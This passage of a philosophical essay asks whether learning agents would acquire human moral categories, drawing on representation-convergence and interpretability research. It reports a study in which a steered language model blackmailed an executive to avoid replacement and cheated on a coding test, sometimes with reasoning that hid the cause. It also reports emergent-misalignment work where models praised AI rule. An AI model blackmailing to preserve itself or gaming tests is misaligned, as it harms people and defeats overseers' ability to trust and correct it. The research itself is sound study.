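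*Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness* (2023) raises the further problem that there may be conscious experiences nobody has classified as conscious. For example, a farmhand might faintly hear the milking pump all morning without noticing it or being able to report it. Researchers who started from reports could find the kind that explains *cognitive access*, the availability of information for thought and speech, and mistake it for consciousness. The paper argues that treating consciousness as a natural kind can't separate consciousness from cognitive access.

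If several kinds fit equally well, scientists could choose one partly by stipulation. One proposal compares this to how biologists might decide what counts as a species. An agent could adopt the scientists' choice afterwards, but it couldn't work out from brain data alone which kind they would choose.

### Which beings matter morally

An agent that found the human boundary of consciousness still wouldn't know which beings are moral patients. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) adopts *sentientism*, the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it has *valenced* experiences, meaning ones that feel good or bad. On this view, the agent would also need to find out whether a conscious being's experiences can feel good or bad.

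David Chalmers tests this view with *Vulcans*, imaginary beings who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. A Vulcan might still want to advance science or help its neighbours, and Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one. David DeGrazia, considering similar beings, thinks they have nothing at stake because they don't care emotionally whether they achieve their aims. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd finds both judgments somewhat compelling.

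If Vulcans matter, something other than good or bad feelings must explain why. Merely having conscious experience doesn't seem to be enough. Andrew Lee imagines a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness, and he and Shepherd agree that such a life has no value of its own. Adding more neutral experiences doesn't obviously give it any. Perhaps a Vulcan matters because it has goals and thinks in sophisticated ways. But the same would be true of a *zombie*, an imaginary being that functions just as a person does but feels nothing. Shepherd concludes that anyone who thinks Vulcans matter should feel some pressure to accept that consciousness isn't necessary for moral status. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several theories that lead to the same conclusion, including ones on which having desires or being an agent is enough.

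Kammerer goes further and argues that phenomenal consciousness probably has no distinctive moral importance. He assumes that minds are entirely physical, and that consciousness isn't what it seems to be when we look inward. He then gives two arguments:

- *Indeterminacy.* If there is often no fact about whether a creature is conscious, as in the octopus and robot cases, consciousness can't play the moral role that people give it.
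- *Justification.* People believe consciousness matters largely because of how it seems from inside. If it seems different from what it is, this is poor evidence of its importance.

Kammerer allows that a conscious creature can matter, but he draws an analogy with sexism. Men have rights, but none that women lack. Similarly, felt pain might be bad without being much worse than the most similar state that nobody feels.

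Leonard Dung replies that our concept of consciousness may include enough truths about what consciousness does to pick out a single natural kind. He adds that the concept may also include the idea that most creatures are either definitely conscious or definitely not. But including that idea helps only if some property fits it, and Bayne and Shea leave open whether one does.

Kammerer's argument from justification seems weaker when applied to suffering. A cow with a broken leg would presumably try to escape her pain whether or not she, or anyone else, had mistaken beliefs about its nature. Kammerer could accept this and reply that the most similar state that isn't felt would make her try just as hard. If he is right, an agent that tracks functional distress but has no category for felt suffering might not be missing anything of great moral importance, though on Strawson and Parfit's view it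 might be missing the most important thing about the cow.

### What the farm manager would track

The manager's reasons to track each category depend on what it is trying to do:

| | Predicting cows | Controlling cows | Dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional distress | Yes, if it affects later observations | Yes, if it changes the best action | Yes, because people react to its signs |
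| Felt suffering | Not separately from its physical basis | Not separately from its physical basis | Mostly what people believe about it |
| Moral patienthood | No | No | Which beings people treat as moral patients |

To get cows into the milking robot, the manager needs to know what they avoid and how strongly. A lasting internal state that affects many of a cow's choices is therefore useful to represent. The manager can still ignore distress that doesn't affect its goals, such as the chronic pain that didn't affect milk. A variable for distress would often match felt suffering, but the manager would have no reason to correct the variable when the two differed.

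The manager has more reason to use these categories when people are involved. The farmer may be more upset by a cow that bellows during a painless procedure than by a silent one in agony, so the manager should represent what the farmer *thinks* each cow feels. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers octopuses and crabs but not insects, and an agent can learn that list without any view about what crabs feel.

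Beliefs about machines vary more. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it. On the podcast Conspicuous Cognition, Henry Shevlin predicts that the public will attribute consciousness to AI far sooner than the science can support. An agent predicting what both philosophers and the public will say would have to model their judgments separately, as with the two villages that disagreed about cockfighting.

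Suppose the farmer tells the manager to make sure that nothing in the barn suffers. The manager can predict what the farmer would say about the cows, but the farmer may never have thought about the flies. As with the cryonically suspended brain, his examples don't cover the case. A moral realist might say that flies either are or aren't moral patients, and that the farmer could find out which by learning more about them. AlexMennen, who rejects moral realism, thinks that learning about a very different kind of mind could give people new moral opinions rather than reveal ones they already had. In that case, the manager would have no opinion to predict until the farmer had formed one.

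## Evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers can look inside a trained AI system for the categories it uses, which they cannot do with an imaginary alien. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph of a cow, into a long list of numbers called a *representation*, and computes its answer from that list. If networks with different designs and training represent the same things in similar ways, that is some evidence that a learner's categories depend more on the world than on the learner.

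### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should learn much the same model.

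Huh and colleagues compared vision and language networks using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language network represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score was the average fraction of these neighbours that matched, and unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

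They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by judging which things tend to occur together. With ideal training, the similarity between the representations of a and b becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant.

Suppose cows and milking machines each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%. Their similarity is then log(0.04/0.01), or log 4, plus the constant. If every scene has exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

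This assumption fails when a caption contains something a picture can't show. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", and pictures can't show many morally salient categories either. A photograph of a man leading a heifer through a gate doesn't show whether he owns her. Huh and colleagues suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a vision network to learn *stolen*.

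### What converges?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two statistical problems with the original test. Some similarity measures give higher scores to networks with longer lists of numbers, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 32-layer networks offer 1,024 chances to find a good match by luck.

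Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recording the best score each time. If τ is a score that only about 5% of the shuffles beat, a raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 falls to 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, a measure that compares all the similarities at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the ability of the language model, and afterwards only 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on one overall map.

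Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match very well. With only 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. A larger collection lets each network find a closer match by its own measure of similarity. Shown a car, a vision network may pick another car in the same pose, while a language network picks a caption about the same model of car. The score stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, so the networks do seem to group items similarly at a broad level.

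Two later papers dispute what these results mean. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each network's representation into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. Better networks had more links in common, which suggests that they share some structure beyond local neighbourhoods. But the lengths of those links matched much less closely. When the scoring was changed so that a 10% difference in length reduced a shared link's weight to about 0.4, the overall score fell to between 35% and 39% of its original value. When a 1% difference reduced the weight by the same amount, the score fell to about 6%.

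Shi, Han and colleagues pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that a tree of this kind always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. Shi and colleagues also found that the shuffling correction can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend, so they consider it an open question whether networks are converging on an overall map.

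These studies all find some agreement about which things are alike, but how much more they find depends on what they count as a match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess the Platonic hypothesis until we specify what to compare and which differences to ignore. Suppose two networks each use 4,096 numbers to describe each of 1,024 items. If we allow any linear transformation between the networks, we can turn almost any set of descriptions into any other, so convergence becomes trivial. Hardly any two networks would match if we required every distance to be the same.

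Similarity may also come from the networks' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Training made these models less alike, so a high score between two language models isn't necessarily evidence that they have learned the same thing about the world. This is less of a problem when comparing vision and language networks, where shuffling the captions removes any similarity that doesn't depend on the content.

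### How people and machines sort objects

Networks could have concepts that resemble each other's but differ from people's. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues compared two AI systems directly with people. They gave the systems three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that accounted for the systems' choices. Many of these dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups, such as animals, food and tools, much like those in human judgments.

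This shows that, when asked, the systems can sort objects as people do. But a system that has read millions of descriptions of hammers could predict which object a person would pick even if its internal categories were different.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' internal representations with data from classic psychology experiments in which people sorted items and rated how typical each was of its category. The representations formed broad clusters that matched human categories well above chance. They were much worse at capturing typicality, such as people's judgment that robins are more typical birds than penguins. On the study's measure of how well categories balance simplicity against lost detail, the models did better than people, whose categories keep distinctions that look wasteful.

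But a distinction that looks wasteful for compression may be useful for something else. Someone who wants to know whether an animal might escape over a fence has good reason to distinguish robins from penguins. The measure doesn't account for how people use their categories, so it can't show that those categories are inefficient for human purposes.

Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern using ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 everyday classes. On a measure dominated by broad differences, vision and language networks agreed 83 to 92% as much as vision networks agreed with each other. On a measure that ranks every pair of photographs by similarity, the figure was only 51 to 58%. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. So missing detail explains only part of the gap, and the two kinds of network also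 seem to organise the same details differently.

This is encouraging for everyday concepts like *cow* but less so for moral categories, which often separate things that are alike in most other ways. For example, almost any representation of events in a barn would group slapping a cow to move her away from a fire with slapping her for fun. Two networks could therefore agree perfectly about cows, people and slaps without sharing a category for cruelty.

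### Emotion concepts in a language model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a morally relevant family of concepts. It examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, and averaged the model's internal activity as it processed them. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average, which gave a direction in the model's representations for each emotion. The model's activity along the *afraid* direction, for example, rises and falls with fear in the text.

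These numbers respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said that they felt great after taking a painkiller and wanted more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the message from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the variable for *terrified* went up, although the user still sounded happy.

The variables' structure also resembles that of human emotions. The main difference among them correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, based on 45 emotions rated in an earlier study. Another difference correlated at 0.66 with how intense the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might produce the same pattern.

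The researchers tested whether the model uses these variables by changing them and observing the results, a technique called *steering*. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and each activity got a rating like a chess player's. Adding *blissful* to the model's internal activations while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. An increase of that size would make the model choose the activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Adding *hostile* lowered the rating by 303 points.

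Steering also changed whether the model behaved badly. In a fictional blackmail scenario, the model was an office assistant that learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model for this scenario because the released version recognised it as a test too often. In another test, the model had to write a program to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. It could say so or cheat with a shortcut that only worked on the test cases.

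| Change to the model | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More *desperate* | 72% | 100% |
| Less *desperate* | 0% | 0% |
| More *calm* | 0% | 0% |
| Less *calm* | 66% | 100% |

In at least one case, the model cheated after researchers made it more desperate, but its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so an observer who read only the text would have missed the cause. Adding *happy* and adding *sad* both made blackmail less common, so the effects didn't depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad.

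So the model tracks these emotions and uses them in its reasoning. But the variables mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. When two people talk, the model uses one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. It uses the same sets for humans, AI assistants and characters in stories.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state, closer to the mood-like memory that Nayebi's theorem describes. They trained a readout to identify a character's emotion even when the character hid it or was talking about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signals had little to do with emotion, so the readout had probably learned quirks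 of its training examples. The model might still keep track of a lasting state by using earlier parts of the conversation, which its design allows.

### When bad behaviour spreads

A language model trained to do one bad thing can then behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues found this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training a model to write code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised violence or said that AI should rule over humans, although the training examples were all coding tasks. When the users in the training examples said they needed the flawed code for a class, the effect largely disappeared.

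This comparison is some of the best evidence that a model represents a morally salient category. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model's later behaviour must have depended on the purpose of the flaws. *Deceiving someone who trusts you* can explain the difference because it applies to only one of the cases, whereas *writing insecure code* applies to both.

A broad variable for good and bad conduct would also explain why the behaviour spreads. If a model already has such a variable, training can make it produce harmful code by changing it. To behave badly only when writing code, the model would have to learn an extra rule about when to do so. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would lead a model to learn a narrow task just as well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They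 also found that training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the narrow task and on unrelated questions.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on different kinds of harmful examples. For each model, it estimated a direction that separates bad answers from acceptable ones. It then copied the output of small parts of each trained model into the original model to see which parts contributed to that direction. Three of these parts were in the same places in different models, and activity copied from one model could partly replace activity in another.

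The replacement was only partial, and Zhang and colleagues found that the bad behaviour spread to some questions much more than others. The model's activity before the harmful training partly predicted which questions would be affected. A single switch between good and bad wouldn't produce this pattern by itself. The model may have several related variables, or one broad variable that matters more for some questions.

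The variable might also represent a type of character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a feature associated with morally bad characters in the training text strongly influenced whether a model misbehaved. Such a model may have learned from novels and internet arguments what sort of person does harm, and then written as that person would. It would be using *bad* much as Hare's inverted-commas speaker does, to predict how people use the word or how a villain behaves. None of these experiments isolates a variable for cruelty, consent or theft.

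### What systems inherit from human text

Language models learn from human writing, so their categories resemble ours, as we might expect. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that human text already contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame. A model could learn them by compressing the text, without any emotional life of its own. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a variable that helps the model predict how frightened people behave will also affect what it writes.

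Sofroniew and colleagues think their model probably inherited its emotion concepts in this way. Its patterns of emotional activity were similar before and after it was trained as an assistant, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on difficult ones. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotional directions were consistent across several languages, including Hindi. But humans speak all these languages, and the claim covers only languages and styles that the training data represent reasonably well.

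Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that any capable agent would need the category *fear*. If it would, we can be sure of finding the category in a language model. If it wouldn't, there is still perhaps a 95% chance of finding it, because the model has read so much about frightened people. Finding it should therefore raise our estimate only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

If an agent that had learned nothing from people had only a 10% chance of acquiring the category by accident, finding the category in that agent would raise our estimate to about 91%. The exact numbers are guesses, but a result we would expect either way is weak evidence.

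The findings do support the narrower claim that an agent that predicts people in detail will acquire many of their categories. The opposite result would have been more informative, because if a model trained on millions of stories about fear had no variable for it, we could hardly expect to find one in an agent that manages a dairy and whose only data were milk weights.

Pictures have the same problem, because people decide what to photograph, where to point the camera and which pictures to publish. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want AI systems to think like humans and may choose designs accordingly, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts how proteins fold and one that only steers a car may have very little in common.

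### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used simple readouts of its internal activity at many stages of training to look for concepts that human players use, such as how well protected the king is and how many moves each side's pieces have. They found little of this information at first, but they could read out many human concepts as the program improved. AlphaZero also came to value the pieces roughly as chess books do, with a rook worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

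Later work found concepts that human players lacked. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), looked for directions in AlphaZero's representations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it helped a weaker version of the program learn to choose better moves and was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and afterwards they did better on new positions of the same kind.

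AlphaZero therefore had both human and non-human concepts, as Freiesleben expected of neural networks in general. It trained without human games, so it can't have learned the human concepts from them. The grandmaster study is also mildly encouraging about whether people can learn alien concepts, since the players learned something from a few examples, but four players is a very small sample.

But chess makes agreement unusually easy, because people and AlphaZero play on the same board, with the same pieces and for the same goal, all of which people invented. This is like giving a farm manager a finished list of states and rewarding it for exactly what the farmer wants. A readout also shows only that the information is available, so McGrath and colleagues' results are better evidence that AlphaZero tracks the king's safety than that it uses this information in its reasoning. Nothing in chess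 can suffer, so players have no reason to consider the welfare of the pieces.

Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained agents, without human examples, to play a video game in which two teams try to capture each other's flag. The agents saw only the picture on the screen and learned by playing thousands of games with and against one another. Some of their artificial neurons came to respond to specific situations, such as a teammate carrying a flag. So an agent can develop a distinct variable for a partner's situation simply because the partner matters to its success.

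This is closer to a moral category than anything in chess, but *carrying a flag* is part of the game's rules, and an opponent who gets hit soon returns to play unharmed. Agents that can do lasting damage to each other would be a better test. Researchers have also done little to explore whether networks that predict the results of actions converge on similar models of the physical world, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026).

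### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to use agents that have learned nothing from people. Suppose we train several agents to live on a simulated farm, with no human text, pictures or demonstrations. Their bodies can be injured, which slows them for many days. They can store food, take food from one another's stores, and work together to repair a pump that none can repair alone. We reward each agent only for its own survival, because rewarding it for helping the injured would build in the category we hope to find.

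In some groups, the agents should depend on each other, while in others each agent should have its own pump and be able to do well alone. If agents track cheating and distress because they need to cooperate, these categories should be common in the first kind of group and rare in the second. The agents should also have different designs and senses, because otherwise any agreement between them might reflect their common design, as it seems to in untrained language models.

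Researchers would then look for variables that track *injured*, *in distress*, *stole food* and *broke an agreement*. They should choose the categories, the kind of readout and the required accuracy in advance. If they looked for 171 categories and accepted any result with a 5% chance of occurring by luck, they could expect about nine false discoveries. They should also search for categories that predict the agents' choices well but have no human name.

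A readout for *stole food* might instead be detecting a related category, such as *likely to face retaliation*. If 95% of thefts in training lead to retaliation, and nothing else does, the readout could appear almost perfect. The researchers would need cases that separate the two categories, such as thefts that nobody will discover and attacks on agents that did nothing wrong. If the categories agreed in only half of these cases, a readout that detected retaliation would identify theft correctly only half the time. A readout for distress needs similar tests, such as a badly injured agent that hides its injury, or one that limps from an old injury that no longer affects anything else it does.

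*Functional Emotion Without Character* suggests a further test of whether a system has emotions of its own. Its internal state would have to follow its own history and circumstances in ways that the human emotion concepts in its training data can't fully explain. On the simulated farm, researchers could check whether an agent has a variable that stays high for days after the agent is injured and affects many of its choices. They could then check whether the agent uses the same variable for an injured neighbour. Sofroniew and colleagues' model used different directions for the speaker and the listener, but that may be peculiar to systems that learn from dialogue.

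Finally, the researchers would have to change the variable and observe what the agent does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that similarity between networks isn't enough, and that we need to know how a representation contributes to the tasks a system performs. The attention schema experiments included a simple version of this check, and performance fell when researchers interfered with the network's self-model. On the farm, the researchers could make an agent's variable for *in distress* respond to a healthy neighbour. If the agent then brought the neighbour food, it would be using the category, whether it cared about the neighbour or just wanted help with the pump. It would also be using the category if it raided the neighbour's store because it expected no resistance.
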